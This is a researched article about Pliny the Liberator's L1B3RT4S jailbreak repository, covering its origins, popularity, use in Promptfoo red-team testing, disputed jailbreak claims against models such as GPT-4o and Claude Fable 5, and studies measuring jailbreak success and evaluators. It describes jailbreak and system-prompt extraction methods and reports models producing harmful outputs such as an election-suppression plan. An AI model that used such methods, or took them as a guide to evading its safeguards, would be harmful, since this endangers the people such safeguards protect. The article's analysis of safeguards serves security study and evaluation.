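# L1B3RT4S: Pliny the Liberator's public collection of AI jailbreaks

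## What is L1B3RT4S, and where did it come from?

L1B3RT4S is a public collection of jailbreaks for AI models, stored as plain text. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The collection is on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work, under the account elder-plinius. The account's owner uses the pseudonyms Pliny the Liberator and Pliny the Prompter. The collection's name is *libertas*, Latin for freedom, with digits in place of some letters. The notes to *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's December 2025 podcast interview with Pliny, spell the name with letters only.

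L1B3RT4S is a GitHub repository, a set of files stored with a record of every change to them. Stuart Millar, an AI engineer at the security company Rapid7, described it to the trade publication The Stack as "a battery of jail breaks that can be applied to different models." Other GitHub users can star a repository (bookmark it publicly), fork it (copy it to their own account), or propose changes to its owner. L1B3RT4S had 18,851 stars and one contributor in May 2026, according to beam's *Is elder-plinius/L1B3RT4S still actively maintained?* (2026), a page on a site that tracks software projects. Outsiders do offer material, and another tracker page, SourcePulse's *L1B3RT4S*, showed seven proposed changes within thirty days in September 2025. But the count of one contributor suggests that Pliny alone decides what goes in.

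### Pliny the Liberator

Most of what Pliny has said publicly about how he started comes from an interview with VentureBeat (2024), which approached him in May 2024 after he jailbroke OpenAI's new GPT-4o model. He said he had started "about 9 months ago", which would be around August 2023, and had never jailbroken anything before. But the same article dates the launch of his online community to May 2023, so one of the two dates must be inexact.

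The community is BASI PROMPT1NG, a server on the group-chat platform Discord. Pliny says it began with him and a handful of Twitter acquaintances who had noticed his early posts, and that they set one another red-teaming games to pass the time. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Companies hire people to do it, and Pliny told VentureBeat that his income came from contract work, including some red teaming. The server had 40,000 members by the time of the Latent Space interview, his first major podcast appearance. The producers altered his voice and that of his colleague John V to protect their identities. Both men also belong to BT6, a group of 28 hackers who work on AI security.

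Pliny took his pseudonym from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist and admiral who compiled an early encyclopedia and died after sailing towards the eruption of Vesuvius. He admires the Roman's curiosity and nerve. The word "liberator" is at least partly serious. "I intensely dislike when I'm told I can't do something," he told VentureBeat, adding that a new jailbreak feels to him like both freeing the AI and beating the well-funded researchers on the other side. He would like companies to remove what he calls the chains, partly to promote free information and partly because he thinks this would make a future conflict between people and sentient AI less likely.

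### What a jailbreak is, and why one is possible

*Sidestepping ChatGPT's guardrails 'like a video game' for jailbreak enthusiasts* (Metz, 2023) reports that the term "jailbreak" comes from iPhone owners who got around Apple's restrictions to install their own apps, and that people who got around the restrictions on chatbots later adopted it. The comparison is a little misleading, because jailbreaking a phone changes its software, while jailbreaking a chatbot usually involves only rewording the prompt and leaves the model unchanged.

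Words alone can be enough to get past a model's refusals because safety training doesn't remove what the model learned earlier. A language model first learns from an enormous body of text, including whatever that text contains about chemistry, locks or malicious software. Safety training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of sample answers steer the model towards the answers they prefer. A researcher, Singh, said in Science News' *AI chatbots can be tricked into misbehaving. Can scientists stop it?* that "you're just changing the way it expresses things," and that the information about how to build a bomb is still there.

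An experiment from 2023 fits this account. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) put a large set of forbidden questions to six language models, both on their own and with jailbreak prompts that users had shared online. The questions covered thirteen areas from OpenAI's usage policy, including malware, hate speech, legal opinions and political lobbying. Models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback resisted the plain questions fairly well but did poorly when the same questions came inside a jailbreak prompt. The best five prompts succeeded 95 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. Dolly, another of the six, answered about 86 per cent of the forbidden questions without a jailbreak. The models that refused were evidently already able to answer, and the jailbreak prompts only changed whether they did.

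Such an answer may be wrong, since jailbroken chatbots make things up just as other chatbots do. Models also decline some harmless requests. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Metz that he had used a jailbreak to make ChatGPT predict the winner of a college basketball tournament, which it had resisted doing. It chose Gonzaga University, which did not win.

Writers on the subject also use the term "universal jailbreak", which can mean either a method that works across many kinds of forbidden request, so that a user can swap in any question, or one that works across many models. Latent Space uses it in the second sense and compares such prompts to skeleton keys. A prompt can be universal in only one sense. For example, it may get one company's model to answer every kind of question but fail on a rival's model.

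Safety training is also only one of the safeguards a company can use. Many companies add a safeguard classifier, a separate system that checks the user's request or the model's answer and can block it or send it elsewhere. Either safeguard can fail while the other works. A prompt may get the model to answer, only for the classifier to delete the answer, or a request may get past the classifier and be refused by the model. In a product with both, an attacker has to get past both. A report that someone has "jailbroken" a product therefore doesn't by itself establish which safeguard failed.

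Classifiers differ in how much protection they add. Shen and colleagues tested three that were available in 2023, from OpenAI, OpenChatKit and NeMo Guardrails, and found that they lowered the success rate of jailbreak prompts by only about 9, 3 and 2 percentage points, respectively. When VentureBeat asked Pliny which systems gave him the most trouble, he named those with strict filters that wiped the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot, and those that limited the kind of input he could give. He said gemini-pro, Haiku and GPT-4o were easy. His answer doesn't really conflict with the experiment, since it is one practitioner's impression and concerns different filters.

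Another limit of classifiers is that they protect a model only where the company runs it. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produced, and run it on their own machines without the classifier, which leaves only the safety training.

### Earlier public collections

Public jailbreak libraries existed before Pliny's. Early in 2023 Alex Albert, then a 22-year-old computer science student at the University of Washington, set up Jailbreak Chat, a website for prompts from Reddit and other forums and some of his own. Visitors could add prompts, try other people's and vote on how well each one worked. Metz reported in April 2023 that Albert also had a newsletter with several thousand readers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, reposted one of Albert's jailbreak-related posts and wrote that the company was considering paying outsiders to look for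 weak spots.

Shen and colleagues took 79 prompts from Jailbreak Chat and noted that it stopped updating after May 2023, the month Pliny's Discord server opened. Their study is the best survey of the jailbreak scene before L1B3RT4S. They gathered 15,140 prompts of every kind from fourteen sources on Reddit, Discord, websites and existing datasets, covering December 2022 to December 2023, and identified 1,405 (about 9 per cent) as jailbreak prompts. They relied largely on users' own labels, then had three people check a sample of 400 by hand; the three agreed almost completely.

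Of the 803 accounts that had posted a jailbreak prompt, 632 had done so only once. Just 28 had posted them over more than a hundred days, averaging about nine prompts each. Until August 2023, most of the prompts appeared on Reddit and Discord. From September, about three quarters came from websites that collect prompts, chiefly FlowGPT, which supplied 405 over the whole period.

Compared with that crowd, Pliny is an outlier because he kept producing jailbreaks and collected them in one place under one name. The study has no information about him. Its data end in December 2023, and the six Discord servers it drew on, which the researchers found by searching for "ChatGPT", do not include BASI.

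The researchers also reported their findings to OpenAI, three other model developers and FlowGPT. In computer security, telling the affected developer about a flaw before making it public is called responsible disclosure. One of the five had acknowledged the message by the time the researchers submitted their paper.

### When it appeared and how it is organised

L1B3RT4S very probably dates from 2024, though the month is uncertain. In September 2025 SourcePulse listed the repository as one year old, which could also mean late 2023 if the site rounds down to whole years. The repository must have existed by about October 2024, because in January 2025 Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, had an entry for it last refreshed three months earlier. This fits a remark Pliny made early in 2025, after an attack on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, when he wrote that he had used L1B3RT4S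 to put material online "months ago", as The Stack reported. In his May 2024 interview, he talked about his posts on X and the Discord server but did not mention a GitHub collection. That would fit a start in the second half of the year, but it is weak evidence, since nobody asked him about one.

The repository's README, the text on its front page, advertises "Totally harmless liberation prompts for good lil AI's!" and promises to liberate every flagship model. The whole project takes this tone, and neither claim should be read as a literal description. SourcePulse notes that whether the prompts are harmless depends on what the jailbroken model writes, and that they may work much better on some models than on others.

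The collection is organized by company and model, so each prompt has a named target. Failure First, a research programme that tests AI systems against attacks, counted 149 prompts for 40 platforms. The largest group, 35 prompts, is for versions of Apple Shortcuts, an automation app. OpenAI has 20, Google 19, Anthropic and Alibaba 8 each, and xAI 7. Some thirty other providers have one or two each. These counts don't reliably show how hard a company's models are to jailbreak, because a prompt that keeps working doesn't need to be replaced, and a long list may only mean that a company has released many versions.

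Failure First describes the collection as the prompt library of G0DM0D3, a later open-source program by Pliny. Its count of 149 prompts is therefore for the bundled version, and the repository may hold a somewhat different number at any given time. Failure First also spells the collection's name L1B3RT45, with a 5 at the end, as does the index entry at Ecosyste.ms. Failure First uses the spelling L1B3RT4S for a selection of six prompts that it made for its own purposes.

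Pliny keeps a second collection, CL4R1T4S, which is easy to confuse with L1B3RT4S because the names follow the same pattern (*claritas* is Latin for clarity). It contains system prompts, the hidden instructions that a company gives its model before the user types anything, such as what role to play and which subjects to avoid. A leaked system prompt shows outsiders what the company told its model to do, whereas a jailbreak gets the model to do what the company forbade. SourcePulse lists CL4R1T4S as a separate repository, about six months old in September 2025, which would place its creation around March of that year. The interest in such prompts is older. When BASI was still a few friends, one of their games was to extract the instructions of custom GPTs, the versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks.

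## How widely has it been followed, and how has it been received?

L1B3RT4S is popular by GitHub's standards, but it gained stars much faster in 2025 than in 2026. It had passed 10,000 stars by early August 2025. The later counts come from SourcePulse, beam, and SourcePulse's *Jailbreaks-GPT-Gemini-deepseek-*, a January 2026 page that covers a smaller jailbreak repository and lists L1B3RT4S as a similar project.

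| Date of count | Stars | Latest change to the collection |
|---|---|---|
| Early August 2025 | over 10,000 | no date given |
| 18 September 2025 | 12,818 | 5 days earlier |
| January 2026 | about 17,000 | about 2 weeks earlier |
| 23 May 2026 | 18,851 | 17 February 2026 |

The repository gained 1,345 stars in the thirty days before the September count, or about 45 a day, but only 189 in the thirty days before the May count, or about 6 a day. The average between counts also fell, from roughly 35 new stars a day between September and January to roughly 15 a day between January and May. These two averages are approximate because SourcePulse rounds the January figure to the nearest thousand.

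In May, beam nonetheless labelled the repository "accelerating" and called it one of the fastest-rising tools in its niche. The label depends partly on the most recent week, when the repository gained 135 of the month's 189 stars. That was about 19 a day, up from about 2 a day in the preceding three weeks. beam gives no reason for this late-May burst, which was less than half as fast as the growth in September. beam's definition of "accelerating" also mentions fresh changes and a growing number of contributors, but Pliny was the only contributor to L1B3RT4S and had changed nothing for three months. The repository scored 0.1 out of 10 on beam's own growth scale.

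Few jailbreak repositories have nearly as many stars. One on SourcePulse's January page had 470 after seven months, and several others probably have fewer. In September SourcePulse placed L1B3RT4S in the top 3.9 per cent of the projects it tracks. CL4R1T4S, Pliny's collection of system prompts, had about 10,000 stars that month and about 12,000 in January, so some of L1B3RT4S's followers seem to be interested in Pliny's work in general.

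### What stars and forks leave out

SourcePulse lists Elie Bursztein, who leads cybersecurity at Google DeepMind, and Georgios Konstantopoulos, the chief technology officer of the investment firm Paradigm, among the people who have starred the L1B3RT4S repository. Starring a repository takes one click and reveals little about the user's reasons, but Google's models are among the collection's main targets, so someone in Bursztein's job has an obvious reason to monitor it.

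The star count also misses people who read the repository and copy its prompts without a GitHub account. People don't usually remove their stars when a prompt stops working, so the total tends to rise even if the collection becomes outdated. A star also doesn't show whether the user ever tried a prompt, whether the model complied, or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

Fork counts indicate use slightly better than star counts, because a person who forks a repository has at least copied it. But people also fork a project to keep a backup or propose a change to its owner, and many never open the copy again. Fork counts also exclude prompts that people paste into forums and chat groups. Neither SourcePulse nor beam gives a fork count for L1B3RT4S, so there is no dated series to compare with the star counts.

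### Use in testing tools and research

The clearest evidence that people use the collection comes from Promptfoo, a tool developers use to test language models and the applications they build on them. Promptfoo's *Pliny prompt injections for LLMs* describes a plugin that downloads prompts directly from L1B3RT4S. The plugin picks some at random, sends them to the system under test, and checks that the model refuses them or otherwise handles them properly, and that it doesn't just repeat them back.

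This test has some weaknesses. The plugin sends five prompts by default, about 3 per cent of the 149 that Failure First counted, so it could easily miss one that works. It chooses prompts at random, so one written for a Google model may go to an OpenAI model. It also fetches the current version of the files, so the test can change whenever Pliny edits them, and a developer whose system does better this month than last can't be sure that the system has improved.

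It is also hard to say how many developers run the plugin. They have to add it to their configuration themselves, and Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* counts 157 plugins. The plugin does show that the makers of a security tool thought the prompts worth testing against. It also gives the collection a defensive use that the star count doesn't measure, since one developer can run the prompts many times without visiting the repository.

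Promptfoo lists the collection's licence as AGPL-3.0, which lets anyone copy and change the material but requires anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. SourcePulse found no licence stated in the README, but Promptfoo refers to a separate licence file.

Academic researchers seem to have made much less use of L1B3RT4S. *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"; Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 272 studies of attacks on language models and defences against them. It merged the datasets it found into JailbreakDB, which it describes as the largest public dataset of its kind. JailbreakDB's 445,752 prompts, about 3,000 times the number that Failure First counted, come from 48 sources. L1B3RT4S is not one of them, although some of its prompts may have been included through a source that gathers material from the web.

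The difference in size is less impressive than it looks, because four sources supply about 81 per cent of JailbreakDB. One of them, ReNeLLM, accounts for 125,494 entries. It uses a language model to rewrite harmful requests automatically, so a single technique can produce as many entries as its users want. The total also includes harmful requests that make no attempt to get around a refusal, which Hong and colleagues mark separately. They advise anyone testing a defence to sample evenly across the sources so that the largest don't dominate.

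A fairer comparison for L1B3RT4S is with the 1,398 JailbreakDB prompts that Shen and colleagues collected from jailbreaks users had shared online. L1B3RT4S is about a tenth of that size, which is large for a collection with one contributor.

Researchers may have practical reasons for passing over L1B3RT4S. They need material that stays the same so that others can repeat an experiment, and Pliny's files change. Many also want methods that work across models. Hong and colleagues, for example, left techniques specific to one model or provider out of their experiments, and L1B3RT4S is organized by model and provider. These traits make the prompts awkward to use in a controlled comparison, though not less effective.

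### Press coverage

Most coverage is about Pliny and mentions the repository only in passing or not at all. VentureBeat's May 2024 article *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* covers his methods and motives. It also printed his GPT-4o prompt, which OpenAI had already blocked, so readers could find one of his jailbreaks on a mainstream technology site without visiting GitHub.

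The Stack's report from early 2025 paid more attention to the repository and quoted an engineer from outside Pliny's circle on its contents. Decrypt, a news site that covers cryptocurrency and AI, reported on Pliny's jailbreaks in 2025 and 2026, relying largely on his own announcements. According to Decrypt, he also appears in TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2026), which presents its choices as "innovators, leaders, and thinkers". His place on the list is recognition of him, not an assessment of the prompts.

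The Latent Space interview of 16 December 2025 probably contains the longest discussion of the repository itself. Pliny and John V spend about seven and a half of its forty minutes on the ideas behind the prompts, in a segment called "Inside the Libertas Repo: Prompt Engineering as Art". The accompanying notes are admiring and describe jailbreaks that "obliterate guardrails".

The Latent Space notes also report that a distinctive string of characters from Pliny's prompts has become so embedded in models that it appears unprompted in WhatsApp messages. This is possible in principle, because language models learn from public text and people have copied the prompts widely. If it happened often, it would be better evidence of the collection's influence than its star count. But the notes include no examples and don't say how often it happens, and one or two odd messages could have other explanations.

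The podcast network TWiT interviewed Pliny for its programme *Intelligent Machines*. TWiT's *The Truth About AI Guardrails*, a summary written by software and reviewed by a person, says that he publishes jailbreak techniques and companies' hidden instructions, but does not name L1B3RT4S. It presents as fact his view that every major model can be jailbroken, and cites no independent test.

Much of this coverage therefore relies on Pliny's own account. VentureBeat, Latent Space and TWiT interviewed him, and Decrypt worked largely from his announcements. This is natural, since a pseudonymous hacker is often the only person who can explain what he did. But articles that rely on his account don't independently confirm it, and his fame is a poor guide to how well the prompts work.

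### The charge that the exploits are overhyped

In July 2026 a Reddit user who claimed to work on model safeguards at a major cloud company called Pliny's exploits overhyped "slop". According to Daily News' *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits*, an automated digest, the user argued that the techniques are basic and outdated, and that safety teams deal with them easily. The user also said that jailbroken models often produce made-up code or information anyone could find with a search engine, so the posts are more entertainment than research.

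The critic also worries that sensational jailbreaks may frighten the public and lead to strict rules, which would fall hardest on open-source models and on people who run models on their own machines. Pliny favours openness too, so the two seem to disagree mainly about how the publicity affects it.

The critic is anonymous and says they build safeguards. Someone with that job would know a lot about how well safeguards work, but would also have some reason to think well of them. The post criticizes Pliny's public exploits in general, and the digest does not mention L1B3RT4S.

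The techniques may well be basic, but a simple method that still works might matter more than a sophisticated one. If an old trick gets past a new model's safety training, people with little skill or money can probably use it too, and the developer has failed to fix a weakness it could easily have known about. Pliny makes a similar point in the interview with TWiT, where he says that many of his published techniques keep working for months and that old methods often work on new models with minor changes. This is his own account, and the argument depends on evidence that the methods do work.

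There is some independent evidence that a simple attack can beat a complicated one. Hong and colleagues used 100 harmful questions to test sixteen attacks on six models available through companies' interfaces, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4. The most effective was CodeChameleon, which disguises the request in a fixed way and sends it once. On average, it turned a safe answer into a harmful one for about 48 per cent of the questions. PAIR, which has a second language model refine the request, did so for 2 per cent, but GPTFUZZER, another elaborate method that relies on a second model, reached about 35 per cent. The experiment did not use Pliny's prompts.

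The same experiment makes "easily" look doubtful, because it suggests that it is hard to stop the attacks and still answer other users. Of five defences that Hong and colleagues tried on these six models, the strongest was a crude filter that checked the models' answers for banned words. It cut the attacks' average success rate from 26.5 to 2.7 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary multiple-choice questions fell by about 61 percentage points. The mildest defence lowered accuracy by less than 3 points and the success rate by less than 4. The safeguard classifiers that large companies build are presumably far more precise, so the critic may be right about their own employer.

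The critic's remark about made-up or easily found answers is more damaging. If a jailbroken model produces only code that doesn't run, the jailbreak has exposed a gap in its safety training but given the user nothing dangerous. Counting refusals can't show whether the answers are dangerous, so somebody has to judge them, and those judgements can be unstable. Hong and colleagues had a standard classifier rate the same saved answers twice. When it was given the attack prompt along with each answer, it rated between 83 and 94 per cent of the answers harmful, depending on which model had helped to write the attack. When it was given the original question instead, it rated between 3 and 18 per cent harmful.

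## How quickly are new models jailbroken, and how good is the evidence?

In the best-dated cases, Pliny announced a jailbreak within about a day of a model's release. OpenAI presented GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024, and VentureBeat timed Pliny's post at 2:29 that afternoon. Decrypt reported that he claimed success against GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models, on the day they came out in August 2025. The most disputed case is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. Pliny announced the next day that he had "liberated" it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers both his claim and the company's denial.

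| Model | Released | Jailbreak claimed | Time since release | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024, about 10:30 am Pacific | 13 May 2024, 2:29 pm Pacific | about 4 hours | VentureBeat |
| GPT-OSS | August 2025 | same day | less than a day | Decrypt |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 10 June 2026 | about a day | SecurityWeek |

Claims to have jailbroken xAI's Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, followed in July 2026. They add little evidence about speed because the hours of release and announcement are missing. No similarly well-dated claim seems to have appeared for the models released since September 2026.

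All these intervals run from a model's release to the announcement of a jailbreak, whereas the "6 minutes" quoted for DeepSeek v4 is time spent attacking. If an attacker started a week after release and needed six minutes, the interval from release would still be about a week. For a model that outsiders couldn't use beforehand, the time since release is an upper limit on the time spent attacking it, so Pliny can't have worked on GPT-4o for more than four hours unless he had early access. Neither measure includes preparation, and Pliny comes to each new model with years of practice and prompts that worked on earlier ones.

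The cases are also a selected sample, because people post about quick successes, and news outlets may cover them, while failed attempts usually go unreported. The table therefore shows how quickly a model can be jailbroken, but it can't be used to estimate how long a jailbreak usually takes.

### The dispute over Fable 5

To support his claim that he had jailbroken Fable 5, Pliny offered several screenshots and a text that he said was the model's system prompt. He said he had obtained useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives. Some readers accepted this without question. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a short post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treats the jailbreak as a fact and doesn't mention Anthropic's denial.

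Screenshots are especially weak evidence for this model. When a request touches a sensitive area such as cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 automatically passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, so some onlookers asked whether a weaker model had written the answers Pliny posted. Anthropic examined his examples and told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general information that was already public.

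Pliny and Anthropic also disagree about what a jailbreak is. Anthropic says a true jailbreak must get past its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. The company said that Pliny had only overcome the model's conversational refusals, a long-standing weakness of nearly all language models, and that its classifiers work separately from the model. But getting past those refusals is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. Anthropic in effect conceded some weakness in the model's safety training while denying that the classifiers failed.

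Anthropic's denial needs checking as much as the claim does, because Anthropic set the standard, judged the examples and searched its own usage records. It found no sign that anyone had got around the safeguards to obtain dangerous material, but an attack that gets past a classifier might also go undetected in a search of the records.

A company can also be mistaken about where its safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, described a risk report that Anthropic published that August. The classifiers meant to stop help with bioweapons had been off for eleven months on platforms used by contractors, so nobody needed a jailbreak to get past them there. To its credit, Anthropic disclosed the gap itself, but the episode is a reason not to treat its assurances as a substitute for outside tests.

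Matthias Urlichs, a reader of Schneier's blog, thought the jailbreak meant little because Pliny had apparently needed all his tricks and experience that almost nobody else has. That objection is fair when a jailbreak stays with its author, but weaker once the author publishes a prompt that others can reuse. ChatGPT users could paste in the one for GPT-4o until OpenAI blocked it.

### When does an answer count as a success?

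Even when the right model did produce the answer, its content may be made up or easy to find elsewhere, as the Reddit critic of Pliny's exploits pointed out. The answer can also be vague or incomplete, and a screenshot of the first few lines rarely shows whether it is.

Researchers also lack a shared standard for judging jailbreaks. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists seven well-known jailbreak studies that used different standards. Some looked for refusal phrases, some checked whether the answer addressed the question, and others scored how harmful it was or whether it broke a company's policy. These differences alone can make the same attack look strong in one study and weak in another.

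To test the standards, Huang and colleagues wrote 60 malicious questions in six categories and combined them with a range of jailbreak methods. They gave the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and discarded every answer with an obvious phrase of refusal. They then labelled 330 of the remaining answers by hand, counting an answer as a success only if the model had understood the request and given a complete, clear and relevant reply.

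*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports that only 73 of the 330 responses, or 22 per cent, met that standard. Counting every non-refusal as a success, as many early studies did, would have given 330, about four and a half times the number that people accepted. The result shows how far the two counts can differ, but it applies to one small model and a particular set of attacks, so it can't be used to discount Pliny's claims by a fixed amount.

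Mu used these answers, along with 400 from another dataset, to compare six automated evaluators, which are programs that decide whether a jailbreak worked. The evaluator from a benchmark called JailbreakBench agreed with the human labels on 85.5 per cent of the 330 answers, but a program that called every answer a failure would have agreed on 78 per cent. Mu's percentages imply that the evaluator marked about 85 answers as successes, of which about 30 were failures by the human labels, and that it missed about 18 real successes. These errors partly cancel out, so its estimate of the overall success rate would be about 26 per cent, close to the 22 per cent given by the human labels. But any single answer it marked as a success would have about a one-in-three chance of being a failure.

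The best evaluator in the comparison, JADES, breaks the harmful question into smaller questions and scores the answer on each. Its verdicts matched people's on 95.2 per cent of the same answers, and it wrongly counted only 3.9 per cent of the failures as successes, so asking for specifics evidently helps. Mu cautions that both datasets are in English and of moderate size, and that each came from researchers who had also designed one of the evaluators.

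None of this establishes that an answer is correct. Instructions can meet Huang and colleagues' standard by being fluent, complete and relevant, even if they would fail in practice. Huang and colleagues describe one attempt to address this, in which other researchers taught models to refuse questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and then tested whether a jailbreak recovered the right answer. But mathematics may be a poor stand-in for malicious requests, and only an expert or a laboratory test can reliably check the answers to those.

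*Claude will tell you how to manipulate an election* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how journalists at the publication Transformer jailbroke Claude Opus 4.6, by then an older model, after a long exchange. The chatbot produced an 11-page plan to discourage Americans from voting, with 135 fake TikTok personas, 3,000 further accounts, staffing needs and sample posts. This is much stronger evidence of a jailbreak than a screenshot of a model agreeing to help, because the plan is detailed and answers the request. The test couldn't show whether such a campaign would change anyone's vote.

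Observers can disagree even about whether a request was improper. In June 2026, Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, highlighted an argument by the security expert Katie Moussouris about prompts that others had reported as a jailbreak of Claude. Moussouris argued that they were ordinary defensive requests to find bugs, fix them and test the fixes, and that a model unable to answer them would be worse at security work. On that view, the prompts were not a jailbreak. In cybersecurity the same answer can help a defender and an attacker, so a count of successful jailbreaks depends partly on which requests the person counting considers improper.

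### What systematic tests have found

Systematic tests start from a known target and record failures as well as successes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading AI systems, runs the largest public programme. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared two models released six months apart and found that the better-protected one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak. Computer Weekly reports that the time needed rose from minutes to several hours over multiple model generations. The two descriptions are consistent, since 40 times ten minutes, for example, is a little under seven hours.

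These times are for a jailbreak that is universal across kinds of request, not across models. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described "huge strides" but acknowledged that every system tested could still be bypassed in some way.

The 40-fold figure is easy to overstate because it comes from one pair of models and applies to certain categories of malicious request. AISI also found that protection varied between models. A company may defend its model very well against questions about biological weapons and much less well against questions about fraud. The figure is also a year old, and AISI has apparently published no newer comparison of expert time, including for Fable 5 or any later model.

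The main figure for Fable 5 comes from Anthropic, which ran an external bug bounty before release, paying outsiders for finding weaknesses. It reported that more than 1,000 hours of attempts had produced no universal jailbreak. By a standard rule of thumb, if a thousand similar hours pass without a success, one can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below three per thousand hours, or about one every 330 hours. That would be much longer than the several hours AISI's experts needed for earlier models.

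But in a bug bounty, ten hours of a leading specialist's time may be more useful than several hundred hours from beginners, and people who hope to use a method elsewhere have a reason not to report it. The result also covers only universal jailbreaks, so it doesn't rule out isolated successes of the kind Pliny posted.

Automated attacks are another reason for caution about measuring safety in hours of human work. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can do the searching, an attacker may need mostly computing time to break a safeguard that takes an expert many hours. Developers may have strengthened their classifiers in the almost four months between the announcement and Fable 5, but the technique is still evidence against treating a rise in expert hours as steady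 progress towards models that nobody can jailbreak.

### Why quick successes and stronger safeguards can coexist

Pliny's claims and AISI's figures concern different tasks. An attacker needs only one striking answer to post a jailbreak on the day of release, and can choose the question, the wording and the screenshot. AISI's figures are for universal jailbreaks, which must keep working when someone else chooses the questions, including those that the company guards most closely.

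As a simplified example, suppose that a model gives way on only 1 per cent of attempts and that each attempt is independent of the others. After 300 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. A persistent person would very likely get a screenshot of a successful jailbreak, even though the model refuses 99 per cent of the time.

Now suppose someone has a much better method, which works on half of all forbidden questions, but needs it to work on ten questions in a row. The chance of ten successes is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from each failure and a method that works on one question is more likely to work on the next. Both tasks are therefore easier than calculated, but the second is still much harder than the first.

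Classifiers widen the difference. Companies tend to reserve their strongest protection for a few dangerous subjects and rely mainly on safety training for the rest. VentureBeat's examples of answers from the jailbroken GPT-4o were explicit song lyrics and an attempted diagnosis from an X-ray image, neither of which involves weapons. A company could make its bioweapon classifier many times harder to defeat without increasing the time Pliny needs to get explicit lyrics.

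It is quite believable that new models are still jailbroken within a day in the loose sense, and that the best-protected ones have become far harder to jailbreak in the strict sense. Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from Pliny, and outsiders can't repeat a test if the attacker withholds the method, as happened in one case in July 2026. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested, which gives the claim some support, although it did not try to find them on the day of release.

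### How long do jailbreaks last?

VentureBeat's 2024 article says that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o jailbreak. This seems to conflict with Pliny's statement, in the same article's interview, that to his knowledge none of his jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. He said that when people told him a prompt had stopped working, it took only a few retries or small changes of wording to get it working again.

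Both can be right, because a developer can block a particular prompt without removing the weakness behind it. The published text then fails for an ordinary user, who concludes that the company has fixed the problem, while Pliny changes a few words and concludes that it hasn't. His remark about retries also matters, because language models usually vary their answers and a single test therefore can't prove whether a patch worked. A prompt that fails once may succeed on the fourth attempt, and one that succeeds may now do so only one time in ten, down from nine in ten before the patch.

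Open-weight models are different because their developers can't change copies that people have already downloaded. OpenAI can train a safer successor to GPT-OSS, but a jailbreak that works on a downloaded copy will keep working for as long as somebody has that copy.

iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), published on 5 December on a Greek technology site under the byline "newsbot", makes a more serious claim about persistence. It relays a researcher's complaint that Anthropic doesn't answer people who report its mistakes. The researcher had found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude, and reported them to the company, which marked them "resolved". A few days before Anthropic's stock-market flotation, he tried one of the two again with exactly the same prompts, and it worked. He thought even the simplest list of blocked phrases would have caught it.

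The item links to the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, which published Kuszmar's *How I Turned AI to the Dark Side* (2026) on 14 July. The article describes weaknesses that had let Kuszmar obtain dangerous instructions from nearly all the major language models. Because it appeared months before the retest, it can support only the original jailbreaks. The evidence for the retest is therefore the researcher's word, presumably Kuszmar's, as reported in an automated news item.

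*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a security notice from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University dated 25 April 2025, describes a jailbreak also called "Inception" that affected several AI services. It is very probably the same jailbreak, because Kuszmar's collaborators came from that centre. If the retest is accurate, the method still worked on Claude more than nineteen months after this public warning.

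That would be stronger evidence of persistence than Pliny's remark, since the researcher says he changed nothing. Anthropic may have fixed one model and not another, or a later update may have undone the repair. The company may also have closed the report because it considered the answers too general to be dangerous, the standard it had applied to Pliny's examples in June. The researcher says the jailbreaks produced detailed recipes for petrol bombs, instructions for making methamphetamine and advice on enriching uranium. An independent expert could judge whether those answers went beyond public sources, and could repeat the test on a named version of Claude.

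## Does publishing jailbreaks make AI safer or more dangerous?

Pliny gives several reasons for publishing jailbreaks, and not all of them are consistent. He told VentureBeat that responsible red teaming offers the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them before they get out of hand. He called it a public service and thought most companies realised this. He said they had been "quite impressed" with his work and none had banned him. But he also hoped to convince them that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors". He believes that information should be free, and that restrictions deprive users of help with humour, songs and medical or financial analysis that a jailbroken model will provide.

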